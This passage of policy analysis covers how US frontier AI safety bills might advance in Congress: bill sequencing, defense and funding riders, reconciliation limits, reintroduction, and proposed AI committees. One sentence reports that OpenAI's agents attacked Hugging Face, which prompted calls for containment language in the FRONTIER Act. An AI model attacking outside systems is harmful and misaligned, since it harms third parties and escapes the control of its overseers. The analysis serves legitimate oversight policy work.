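The best reason for this order is the time it takes to set up a new regulator. Hashim and colleagues noted that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment. If Trump signed it on 1 March 2027, those parts would start on 1 September 2028. Each month Congress spent on other AI bills first could delay them by another month. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt dangerous models would begin almost immediately, so the delay would mainly affect testing and standards, which are supposed to find problems before an emergency.

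Warner's case for the importance of a frontier bill is stronger than his case for taking it up first, because no such bill was ready. On 5 August the Commerce Committee had four children's bills that it could approve by voice vote but no agreed frontier bill, and cancelling the session wouldn't have produced one. Cruz could have used the summer better by publishing a draft and holding a hearing on it, so that Cantwell and outside experts could raise their objections before September.

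There is also a moral argument for passing consumer bills first. Parents attended the August markup with pictures of children who had died. If their bill was ready, it would be hard to justify telling them to wait for a law on future catastrophes, and the delay might not save the frontier bill anyway. But passing consumer bills first would weaken the frontier sponsors' bargaining position. KOSA had 75 cosponsors, and a senator who wants it badly might accept frontier audits in the same package, but would have no reason to make that trade once KOSA is law.

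This drawback is real but easy to exaggerate. The exchange works only if the frontier bill's sponsors can credibly threaten to hold up a popular children's bill, and few senators want to explain that choice to grieving parents. Blackburn's opponents also mainly wanted preemption in return for KOSA, not frontier safety. Some advocates already support both causes. Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode AI endorsed the CHATBOT Act and signed the September letter, so the frontier bill wouldn't necessarily lose supporters if the children's bill passed.

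Moving both bills together carries the opposite risk, that a dispute about one will damage the other. After Blackburn left the moratorium deal in 2025, Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that the decision "has frozen whatever momentum was left" for KOSA. He also thought it had damaged trust in both chambers. A lobbyist's view a few days after the collapse isn't a reliable forecast, and the Commerce Committee did approve KOSA 13 months later. But it approved it as a separate bill, after a summer of talks about a package produced no agreement.

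On this evidence, a chair should usually schedule whichever bill is ready and keep negotiating the other in public. Staff can coordinate the two bills' definitions without making either vote depend on the other. The main exception is a children's bill with broad preemption, because passing it first could override state frontier AI laws before Congress had replaced them.

An AI accident could quickly change the order in which bills move. Schatz told reporters in September that if AI caused a catastrophe before the election, the Senate should return to Washington to deal with it, and that otherwise it should take up the issue in the lame-duck session. A crisis would make floor time much easier to find, but senators would then be choosing among bills that no committee had marked up.

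## Attaching AI provisions to bills that must pass

Sponsors who can't get floor time for an AI bill can try to put its text into a bill that Congress is expected to pass anyway. The three main options are the annual defense authorization, a government funding bill, and a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority. Different people control each bill, and each suits different kinds of text. In the second week of December 2026, the House was considering a defense bill with new controls on AI chips and a funding bill that would extend an expiring cybersecurity law.

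### The defense authorization

Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy, every year for more than half a century. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees each write a version, usually between spring and midsummer, and members then propose amendments on the floor. In the House, the Rules Committee chooses which amendments get a vote. In the Senate, the bill's managers collect agreed amendments into a package, and one senator's objection can keep an amendment out. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the two committees then negotiate a final text with the party leadership, mostly in private. Each chamber usually votes on the result without amending it.

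By custom, the negotiators accept a non-military provision only if the leaders of the committee that normally handles its subject also agree. Export controls belong to the Senate Banking Committee, so three chip bills needed the consent of its chair, Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, consented on 3 December.

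Sponsors who use the defense bill can skip a markup and a separate floor vote, but they still have to deal with the committee chair. The negotiators would probably consult Cruz and Cantwell about the FRONTIER Act's audits, and those two had been unable to agree on a frontier bill all autumn.

Negotiators usually keep text that appears in both chambers' versions of a bill. They can bargain over text that appears in only one version, and they can add material that neither chamber has voted on. They may also drop a provision that both chambers support. Republicans in both chambers had voted to rename the Defense Department the Department of War, a priority for Trump, but *Competing defense bills emerge* (Cole, 2026) found that neither of the texts released in December included the provision.

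AI provisions fit best in the defense authorization bill when they concern the military or the intelligence agencies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot program on tools that secure the data used by military AI systems, and a study of the Defense Department's semiconductor needs. One of its nine divisions is the yearly intelligence authorization. Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, which writes the Senate's version of that division, so his plan to give the NSA early access to frontier models would fit there more easily than a system of Commerce Department audits. Provisions on other subjects can still be included, since two other divisions deal with water projects and forest management.

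Congress has already passed AI law by attaching it to a must-pass bill. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which set up a White House coordinating office and supported research institutes, was part of the defense bill for fiscal 2021. Trump vetoed that bill for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode the veto. But the AI provisions placed no safety duties on companies, so they are a better precedent for the research parts of GAAIA than for its audits.

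### Chip controls in two defense bills

In October 2025 the Senate passed a defense bill containing the GAIN AI Act. According to Steptoe, the act requires companies that want to export advanced AI chips to countries of concern to certify that American buyers have priority. The House version of the bill had no such requirement. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lobbied against the act, the White House opposed it, and the negotiators left it out of the final text. A day after they released that text, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. In August 2026 Steptoe still listed the act as only introduced.

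House Republican leaders also tried to add a clause displacing state AI laws to the 2025 bill, although neither chamber had passed a version containing one. Members of both parties objected, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded in early December that the defense bill wasn't the best place for it. Trump signed his executive order on state AI laws later that month. The final bill restricted American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies. It also required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including systems that might match human abilities across most tasks. Neither provision placed any requirements on the safety teams of American frontier developers.

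Sponsors of chip export controls tried again in 2026 to attach them to the new defense bill. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. The House version again had no chip export controls, but a proposed Senate amendment combining three bills included them. China had objected to the plan in July, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

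| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, and block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months |
| Chip Security Act | Make companies track their chips, to catch smugglers |
| MATCH Act | Push allied countries to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China |

This time the controls reached a negotiated text. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported on 8 December that all three were in a House bill of more than 4,000 pages. It linked the new momentum partly to revelations about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of another company whom US officials accuse of ties to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and Huang told Congress he had shared no sensitive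 information. The controls also had support in both parties. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, championed the AI Overwatch Act, and Senate Democrats had pressed Trump on the subject when he met China's leader in September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

The sponsors had to compromise, and the MATCH Act in the House text was softer than the original, Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld. He said it would still require a ban on several critical tools that companies can currently export to China. McGuire also said that the Commerce Department would have to require licenses for remote access to AI chips, which matters because a company can rent a chip's computing power without importing the chip.

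The wider deal then fell apart, and the House and Senate introduced different defense bills within hours of each other on 8 December. Political Wire's *GOP in Disarray as Defense Bill Deal Unravels* (2026) quotes a Politico report that called this unprecedented. Early on 9 December, it was unclear what had caused the split or how the chambers would resolve it. Scott's approval had removed the last known objection to including the chip controls, but they now depended on House and Senate negotiators settling a dispute that may have had nothing to do with chips. Anyone following an AI provision at this stage has to check both bills, because it may be missing from one or worded differently in each.

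### Government funding bills

A defense authorization can create a program and set a limit on its budget, but it generally doesn't supply the money. Congress supplies it through twelve annual appropriations bills. If those bills are late, Congress passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that usually keeps agencies at their previous spending levels and bars them from starting new programs.

The House and Senate Appropriations Committees write appropriations bills, and the four party leaders join the final negotiations. House rules forbid new policy in an ordinary appropriations bill, and the Senate has a similar rule. Leaders can get around both rules in a large year-end package. The provisions that survive usually provide money, restrict how an agency may spend it, or enact an unrelated bill that all four leaders accept.

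Money is the easiest of these to obtain for AI oversight. Even so, most of the money that GAAIA authorized for CAISI would have needed an appropriation before the office could spend it. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act during a continuing resolution, the Act's new Under Secretary might have legal duties and almost no staff until a full-year funding bill passed. Sponsors therefore need to talk to the appropriators while Congress is still considering the policy bill.

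Spending restrictions, often called riders, can be short and powerful. Since December 2014, Congress has used one to stop the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana laws. A similar rider could stop the department from suing states over their AI laws, but it would not change the underlying law, and Congress would have to renew it in each funding bill.

Bills unrelated to the must-pass bill that carries them are more easily dropped. In December 2024, negotiators included the TAKE IT DOWN Act in a stopgap funding bill of more than 1,500 pages. Trump, then president-elect, and Elon Musk attacked the stopgap for other reasons, and House leaders replaced it with one of about 120 pages that left the Act out. The Act had broad support, but nobody was going to risk a government shutdown over it.

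### A deadline that kept moving

An expiring law can also create a must-pass bill. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the law protecting companies that share cyber threat data, expired at the end of September 2025. GAAIA would have extended it to 2035. Congress had enacted the 2015 law as part of a year-end funding package.

In theory, this gave GAAIA a useful deadline. Businesses wanted the protections restored permanently, and a member who cared about cybersecurity might have accepted frontier audits to get them. The renewal also had plenty of support elsewhere. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that the House Homeland Security Committee had unanimously approved a renewal through 2035, and that Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, had two bipartisan Senate bills with the same end date.

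Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, blocked them all. He wanted an amendment barring the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. GAAIA's study of government pressure on AI companies probably wouldn't have satisfied him.

The deadline was also too easy to postpone. Congress kept reviving the cyber information-sharing law for short periods in funding bills. The September 2026 stopgap extended it to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). In November, business groups tried to get a ten-year renewal into the defense bill instead (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). On 8 December, House negotiators put another extension into a stopgap that would fund the government through 19 March. The law had already lapsed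 several times in two years, and the Trump administration had repeatedly asked for a longer renewal (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

Leaders facing a lapse could choose between a short extension and a 269-page AI package, and the extension was easier. A deadline helps an attached AI bill only if Congress has no easier way to meet it. The administration, business groups and members of both parties supported the renewal, yet one committee chair blocked a long-term version for more than a year. Sponsors of a frontier AI bill with less support should expect at least as much trouble.

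The short extensions also delayed AI provisions that belonged in the cybersecurity law itself. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call that the law's 2015 definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI. But he wanted Congress to add terms such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Each extension kept the old wording. The practical damage seems modest so far, since Daniel hadn't seen much change in how companies share information. He thought the uncertainty might be discouraging new organizations from joining, though.

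### Reconciliation and the Byrd rule

Reconciliation is the only one of the three routes that avoids the filibuster. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution, which instructs particular committees to change spending or revenue by set amounts. Those committees write the changes, and the budget committees combine them into one bill. The Senate can debate that bill for only 20 hours, after which senators vote on amendments and then on passage by simple majority. The majority party's leaders and committee chairs decide what goes in, so they can ignore the minority if enough of their own members vote for the bill.

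The Byrd rule limits what reconciliation bills can include. A senator can object to a provision that doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to its policy purpose. Senators can also object to a provision that increases deficits after the years the bill covers, or that falls outside the jurisdiction of the committee that wrote it. The parliamentarian advises on each objection, usually after hearing both parties' arguments in private. If the objection succeeds, the provision comes out and the rest of the bill continues. Keeping the provision takes 60 votes, a threshold that reconciliation lets the majority avoid for the bill as a whole.

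A large budget effect isn't always enough to keep a provision in a reconciliation bill. In 2021 the parliamentarian advised against including a $15 minimum wage, although the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that it would add $54 billion to deficits over ten years. The provision's main purpose was to regulate what private employers pay. An audit requirement for frontier AI developers would have the same problem. Suppose that fines under the requirement would bring the government $20 million over ten years and that developers would spend $2 billion to comply. A parliamentarian would almost certainly find the revenue incidental to regulating the developers.

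Federal spending on AI can meet this test. The 2025 budget law gave the Energy Department $150 million for work on AI models with the national laboratories, and a later bill could give CAISI several years of funding at once. A policy can sometimes meet the test too if it is a condition on federal money. The parliamentarian allowed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws because Cruz had tied it to new broadband grants, though the Senate then removed it.

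Sponsors of safety rules could try the same technique by offering developers federal computing time in return for outside testing. This would work on a university laboratory or a small company. But a developer that spends $10 billion on its own computers, the kind the FRONTIER Act is mainly meant to reach, could decline the offer.

Reconciliation could also enact only part of a bargain. If a bill combined a fee on frontier developers with a duty to undergo audits, a successful objection could remove the audits and leave the fee. From January 2027, Democrats will be able to use reconciliation without Republican votes, but they still can't regulate AI alone because Trump can veto the bill.

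The three routes suit different parts of an AI agenda.

| Provision | Defense bill | Funding bill | Reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for CAISI | Can authorize it but generally not supply it | Best fit, usually one year at a time | Can supply several years at once |
| NSA testing before a model's release | Good fit in the intelligence division | Can pay for the tests | A duty on companies would probably fail the Byrd rule |
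| Safety frameworks and audits | Possible if the commerce committees' leaders agree | Possible in a negotiated year-end package | Would almost certainly fail |
| Chip export controls | Dropped in 2025; in the House text in December 2026 | Could limit spending on export licenses for a year | Would almost certainly fail |
| Limits on state AI laws | Leaders tried and gave up in 2025 | Possible in a negotiated year-end package | Only as a condition on federal money |

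### Research on omnibus bills and hitchhikers

Glen Krutz's *Hitching a Ride* (2001) is a standard study of omnibus bills, which combine many subjects in one vote. Krutz examined major legislation from 1949 to 1994. To count as omnibus, a bill had to both cover at least three major policy areas or ten narrower ones and be more than one standard deviation longer than the average major bill. Krutz concluded that these packages helped Congress get around gridlock and enact more legislation. Leaders typically started with something most members wanted and added items that would have struggled to pass alone.

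In *More Effective Than We Thought*, Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020) used computers to compare text and find "hitchhikers", introduced bills that became law as provisions of other bills. Scholars had usually counted a bill as successful only if it advanced under its own number. When Casas and colleagues also counted hitchhikers, lawmaking looked more productive, less partisan and less dominated by senior members. They also found that more Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own.

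These results are a good reason not to read too much into Steptoe's count of one enacted AI law. Even the hitchhiker count misses some successes. Casas, Denny and Wilkerson acknowledged in a separate article, *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, that they had not yet considered bills that hitchhiked in a later Congress or bills that became law only in part. Large AI packages seem especially likely to succeed in those two ways. If a future defense bill included only GAAIA's section on CAISI, GAAIA would still count as a failure under this method.

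Neither study establishes that attaching a contested bill improves its chances, because leaders choose what to attach and may choose bills that were already popular enough to pass. Separating the two explanations would require comparing bills whose sponsors tried to attach them to must-pass legislation with similar bills whose sponsors didn't. The comparison would have to include failed attempts such as the GAIN AI Act, but many attempts fail in private and leave no text to match. The finding that hitchhikers make lawmaking look less partisan suggests that attachment works best for bills with support from both parties, which would help a research program more than a power to halt frontier models.

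### Could a full oversight regime travel this way?

The best precedent is the defense bill for fiscal 2019, which included two complete regulatory systems. One was the Export Control Reform Act, the basis for the Commerce Department's chip controls. The other greatly expanded the government's power to review foreign investment in American companies. Both create duties for private businesses and give officials broad discretion, so rules for frontier AI wouldn't be too regulatory for a defense bill. At 74 pages, the FRONTIER Act wouldn't be too long either.

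But members had examined the investment law before the final talks. Negotiators were combining a version the Senate Banking Committee had approved 25 to 0 with one the House had passed 400 to 2. The frontier bills have nothing close to that support, and their sponsors still disagree about who should test models and when an order to stop a model needs court approval. Negotiators meeting in private could settle those questions in a week, but most members would not see the answers until it was too late to change them.

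Members may have only a few days to read a bill that must pass. The House released the latest defense text, which is more than 4,000 pages long, on a Tuesday and could have voted on it that week. Reading that many pages at two minutes each takes about 133 hours, and three days contain only 72. Members rely on staff and specialists to read the parts they care about, which works reasonably well for a familiar subject such as shipbuilding. But few offices have anyone who could judge whether a last-minute change to the definition of a frontier model had excluded a major developer.

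Closed talks are particularly risky for a bill built on an exchange, such as the FRONTIER Act. Negotiators could keep the limits on state law, which technology companies want, and weaken the audits to satisfy one chair. Lawmakers who supported the original bargain would then have to accept the weaker one or vote against the whole defense bill. Sponsors can reduce this risk by getting a committee to approve the full text first and by agreeing in advance which parts must stay together, but they can't eliminate it unless they are among the negotiators.

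Attaching smaller pieces is more realistic. A confidential channel for incident reports, a legal basis for CAISI, and NSA testing before release could each fit in a few pages and do some good alone. But leaders could cite a small provision as proof that Congress had dealt with frontier AI. That risk seems worth taking for a testing program that officials could start building now, but not for a study that a larger bill would have to repeat.

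Even small attachments need checking against bills that haven't passed. For example, the remote-access licenses in the House defense text would need the same exception from the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity rule as other ordinary export decisions. Otherwise, if Commerce refused a foreign developer access to American chips because the developer's model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the developer could challenge the refusal under that rule.

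## Revising and reintroducing bills when a Congress ends

The 119th Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027. The FRONTIER Act, the Risk Evaluation Act, the Kill Switch Act and Warner's bills expire then unless Congress enacts them first. So does the Kids Online Safety Act, even though a committee has approved it. A bill that both chambers pass in the last days of December could still fail. The president has ten days to sign a bill, and if Congress adjourns before then, an unsigned bill dies through a pocket veto, which Congress cannot override.

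### What expires and what survives

Sponsors can reintroduce a bill with the same text when the new Congress begins in January, but it must go through the formal steps again from the start. Much of the work behind a bill has no formal status, so it doesn't expire.

| Part of the work | On 3 January | What sponsors can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Bill number and referral | Expire | The earlier referral, as a guide to the next one |
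| List of cosponsors | Expires | A list of people to ask first |
| Committee approval | Expires | The amended text and the record of any votes |
| Hearing transcripts | Remain public | Testimony that staff can cite without repeating the hearing |
| Comments and letters | Remain with the offices that received them | Objections to check the new text against |
| Discussion drafts | Nothing to expire | The whole text |

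Comments from one Congress can remain useful in the next. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups set minimum terms for any frontier AI law: binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and the right of states to go further. The groups also wanted models examined before companies deploy them internally. None of this depended on a particular bill number, so a drafter can check a bill reintroduced in January against the letter in an afternoon.

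Cosponsors carry over less reliably. Some leave Congress, and those who stay agreed to a particular text. Signing on to the FRONTIER Act in July did not commit the five members who joined Obernolte to a version that treats state law differently.

Party control also determines who leads committees. Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Cantwell, its senior Democrat, is the natural successor. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, estimated in a November letter that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. With 56, they would need four Republican votes to end a filibuster, assuming all Democrats voted together. In the House, a Democratic panel that included Lieu was preparing AI policies in case the party won the majority, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The panel's proposals could compete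 with the bipartisan bills for the new leadership's attention.

### Two bills from the previous Congress

The Future of AI Innovation Act got further than most AI bills. Cantwell introduced it in April 2024 with Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 31 July. The newsletter Transformer reported that the bill would have formally established the AI Safety Institute, the office later renamed CAISI. The institute would have developed standards and voluntary guidelines, and the bill would have created places to test models with the national laboratories. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill, but it expired in January 2025 without becoming law.

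Later bills and drafts took up the idea. The Future of Artificial Intelligence Act (S. 3952) is its closest successor in name and content, and the GAAIA draft and Blackburn's draft also included a legal basis for CAISI. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill on the subject, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The proposal had thus reached roughly the same stage in the other chamber nearly two years after the first committee vote. If Congress doesn't enact the bill by 3 January, the House committee's approval will expire too.

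A sponsor reintroducing a bill like this has to choose which version to revive. In 2024 the committee added a Cruz amendment directing the president to prohibit federal agencies from issuing guidance that AI should be "designed in an equitable way". The sponsor could leave this out by going back to the original text, but the amendment's supporters would probably offer it again. The committee record is therefore useful as a warning even to a sponsor who rejects the committee's text.

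The sponsors of two other bills from that markup also kept pursuing related ideas. Thune and Klobuchar's AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act would have required companies deploying "critical-impact" AI to assess its risks. By 2026 the two senators were negotiating a duty to design models to prevent catastrophes, which would move much of the burden from deployment to development. Hickenlooper's Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy AI Act would have directed the government to write guidelines for outside evaluators, and his November letter again asked for a "robust third-party evaluation ecosystem". Cruz called existential dangers from AI "all theoretical" at the 2024 markup but was later negotiating a bill about catastrophic risk, so a member's past position doesn't reliably predict their next vote.

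The other precedent is a bill that never had a realistic chance of passing. Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) on 19 December 2024, fifteen days before that Congress and his Senate career ended. Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan cosponsored it. Introducing a bill that late mainly puts a finished text on the public record for others to use.

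S. 5616 would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to oversee chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Several of its provisions resemble those in later bills.

| Provision in S. 5616 | Closest match in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same threshold in the FRONTIER Act and the Risk Evaluation Act |
| Under Secretary of Commerce, confirmed by the Senate | An Under Secretary in the July FRONTIER Act; Senate confirmation in Trahan's revision |
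| Federal review before a model's deployment | Early government access in Warner's bills |
| Oversight of advanced chips | Chip export controls in the House defense text, with a different purpose |

These similarities don't prove that anyone copied S. 5616, since the 10^26 threshold, for example, had already appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Still, the list suggests that lawmakers have found it easier to agree on the office and its powers than on the political terms around them. The provisions returned without the original coalition, as none of Romney's four cosponsors leads any of the main frontier bills of 2026.

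Reusing an old bill's text also carries over its mistakes. S. 5616 covers a model only if it is "accessible to users in the United States", yet it calls for reviews before deployment. On a literal reading, the bill doesn't cover a model that nobody outside the company can use yet, so the office couldn't review it before deployment. The phrase "a type of" model in the definition gives the office an argument for a broader reading, but a new bill should explicitly cover models that a developer is training or using internally. S. 5616's list of risks also omits loss of control, which the 2026 bills address.

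Someone reviving the bill would also need to check its numbers. It defines a covered data center as one with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. A data center at that minimum would take about 12 days to reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations at full speed, or about 29 days at 40% of full speed. The two thresholds are therefore reasonably consistent, but they might no longer be if only the model threshold were changed.

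The staffing provision in S. 5616 has been neglected and is worth reconsidering. It would have required eight federal bodies, including the NSA and the Energy Department, each to lend the bill's proposed office at least one employee for a year or more. The July FRONTIER Act authorized no money for its new Under Secretary, and borrowed experts would at least let the Under Secretary's office start work.

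### Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act

On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes the July version, which makes it easier to compare the two.

| Subject | July bill | Trahan's revision |
|---|---|---|
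| State law | Blocks new state duties in three subject areas | A federal floor that states can exceed |
| Official in charge | Under Secretary appointed by the Commerce Secretary | Senate-confirmed head of a new Office of AI Security |
| Independence of evaluators | Licensing rules and a yearly report by Congress's auditor | Stronger requirements |
| Problems short of an emergency | Very large developers must respond to an IVO's recommendations | Corrective orders |
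| Incident reports | Four kinds of incident | Wider reporting |

The largest change is to the clause on state law. According to Trahan's July summary, the clause was "aimed at" frontier-safety laws like those in California, New York and Illinois, which is some evidence that the July text did not protect laws already in force. Clearly making the federal standard a floor removes that dispute, but it also gives up the uniform national rule that the sponsors had offered developers, so the companies that wanted one have less reason to support the bill.

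Senate confirmation gives senators a say in who runs the system and makes it harder for a Commerce Secretary to install a compliant deputy, but it can also leave the job empty. The July bill required three sets of rules within 180 days. If the revision keeps that deadline and becomes law on 1 March 2027, the rules will be due on 28 August. If the president then took three months to nominate someone and the Senate took four months to confirm them, the post would be filled around 1 October. The bill should therefore name an official who can issue the rules in the meantime.

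Stronger independence rules address a weakness in the July bill, under which developers would hire the organizations that judge them. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report each year on how independent those organizations were, but it could identify an evaluator beholden to developers only after that evaluator had approved some frameworks.

The corrective orders would give officials an option between an emergency shutdown and an IVO's recommendations, which the July text didn't expressly require developers to follow. The new power needs a clear boundary, because an official might call a shutdown a correction to avoid the hearing and time limits that apply to emergency orders. Drafters could prevent this by requiring any order that suspends a model to follow the emergency procedure.

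Wider incident reporting could again cover cases dropped when GAAIA became the FRONTIER Act, such as a failed safeguard that the developer repairs before anyone is hurt. There was already pressure to respond to recent incidents. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Subramanyam wanted new language on containing models and a markup in September.

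Trahan's office produced the revision alone, whereas she and Obernolte had produced the July bill together. Ripon Advance reported that Obernolte argued for the July bill partly because it would give developers "clear rules of the road". A federal floor lets states add stricter rules, which permits the patchwork that the July sponsors had promised to avoid, so supporters would need to ask Obernolte whether he still backs the bill. The new House majority could pass Trahan's version without him, but the bill would still need Republican votes in the Senate, and those would be harder to find without its lead Republican.

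Publishing a summary does not change the text of H.R. 9925, so Trahan would need to amend the bill in committee or on the floor, or introduce a new one. If she introduces her own version in January and Obernolte reintroduces the July text, Congress will have two FRONTIER Acts with conflicting provisions on state law.

### The SAFE AI Act and a possible merger

On the same day as Trahan's release, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Don Beyer (D-VA) and Celeste Maloy (R-UT) published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of AI Act (SAFE AI Act). *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy emphasized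 leaving room for Utah's own safeguards. The sponsors published the discussion draft on 2 December, according to a Beyer release carried by Targeted News Service.

The draft goes beyond the FRONTIER Act in at least one important way. A later release from Beyer's office, also carried by Targeted News Service, quotes an assessment that the draft is the first bill to directly address "pacing" and recursive self-improvement. Pacing means limiting how quickly developers advance their models' capabilities, and recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems with little human involvement. Hickenlooper's letter suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement, so he is an obvious person to approach about a Senate companion bill.

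| Subject | What the bills share | What sponsors would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| State law | A federal floor | Only the wording |
| Safety frameworks | Developers must have one | Which developers, and who sets the minimum contents |
| Incident reports | A duty to report | One definition, one deadline and one recipient |
| Outside review | Someone other than the developer checks its work | Who licenses, chooses and pays the evaluator |
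| Emergency power | Government can stop a dangerous model | The degree of danger required, and the route to court |
| Pacing and recursive self-improvement | Nothing comparable in the July FRONTIER Act | Whether to include limits at all |
| Starting dates | Time to prepare | A year for large developers' frameworks in the July FRONTIER Act, against 18 months for most of the SAFE AI Act |

Most of these are ordinary drafting problems. The pacing provisions are different because a member can support audits and incident reports while opposing any limit on how fast American companies advance. A single bill would force that member to vote for or against both. The sponsors could instead merge the shared provisions and keep pacing in a companion bill that uses the same definitions. But the companion might fail, which would be a serious loss for anyone who considers self-improving AI the main danger.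 A sensible compromise would be to offer the limits as an amendment at markup, so that the committee has to vote on them without risking the rest of the bill.

Leaving the two bills separate could recreate the conflict between the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act. If Trahan's revision keeps the July bill's exclusivity rule for emergency orders and Congress also passes the SAFE AI Act, developers could challenge orders under the SAFE AI Act unless that act expressly refers to the rule.

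A merger is at least plausible. Trahan and Beyer had already led a joint appeal in September, announced in Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Trahan would also bring a seat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, where a frontier bill would probably go and where none of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors sits. The SAFE AI Act already has a Republican sponsor, Maloy, who openly wants room for state law.

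### A select committee or a joint one

Some senators think the committees themselves are the problem. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called on 29 September for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Hickenlooper took up the idea in a letter of 19 November (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026) to Schumer and to Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Schumer for the leadership of the Senate Democrats.

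Hickenlooper wanted a committee with "power and resources" that would "complement" existing ones, but he didn't specify in the letter whether it could write bills. The Senate sets a select committee's powers in the resolution that creates it, whatever the committee is called. The Special Committee on Aging can hold hearings and publish reports but can't send bills to the floor, while the Select Committee on Intelligence can do all three.

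A new committee that could not report bills could still hire technical staff, question executives and, if the resolution allowed, issue subpoenas. It could also publish a common definition of a companion chatbot, but the Judiciary and Commerce committees could ignore it, and the FRONTIER Act's Senate companion would still go to Commerce. A committee that could report bills could settle such conflicts itself. However, it would take work from existing chairs, and the Senate would have to decide whether it should also handle bills on AI in Medicare or military targeting.

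Cruz, Ron Wyden of Oregon and other senators have expressed concerns about the proposal. Cruz chairs Commerce and Wyden is the senior Democrat on Finance, so each has an institutional interest in keeping AI bills in existing committees. There is also a practical concern about speed. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) described Democrats as looking for a way to act fast, but it is doubtful that a new committee would help them do that. Opponents can filibuster the resolution, and even after it passes, leaders must choose members and hire staff. If that took until June, the committee would begin learning the subject when Commerce could already have marked up a bill.

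Van Hollen has proposed a joint committee, with members from both chambers. Most joint committees only study a subject, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946, could send bills to both the House and the Senate. Its 18 members developed expertise, and the chambers didn't have to negotiate between separate committee versions of a bill. Critics came to regard it as too close to the industry it oversaw, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A joint AI committee could have the same advantages, but it could also become too close to AI companies, since the few people with relevant experience often come from them.

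Neither kind of committee would change the 60-vote threshold or the president's veto. Van Hollen also wants to change Senate procedure so that bills opposed by powerful companies can't stall indefinitely (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). The current rules are slow, but weakening protections for the minority would also make it easier for a later majority to repeal a federal safety law or preempt state ones. Members can form an informal caucus without a vote, like the bipartisan one in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), but it has no formal power over bills.

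In 2002, twelve standing House committees sent recommendations on the bill creating the Department of Homeland Security to a temporary nine-member select committee, which assembled one text. The House passed the bill about five weeks after creating the select committee. The House majority and the president both wanted the law, and AI sponsors can't reproduce that support. But a temporary select committee suits a coordination problem better than a permanent AI committee, because the existing committees still contribute their expertise and the select committee has authority to reconcile their work by a deadline.

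### A checklist for reintroduction

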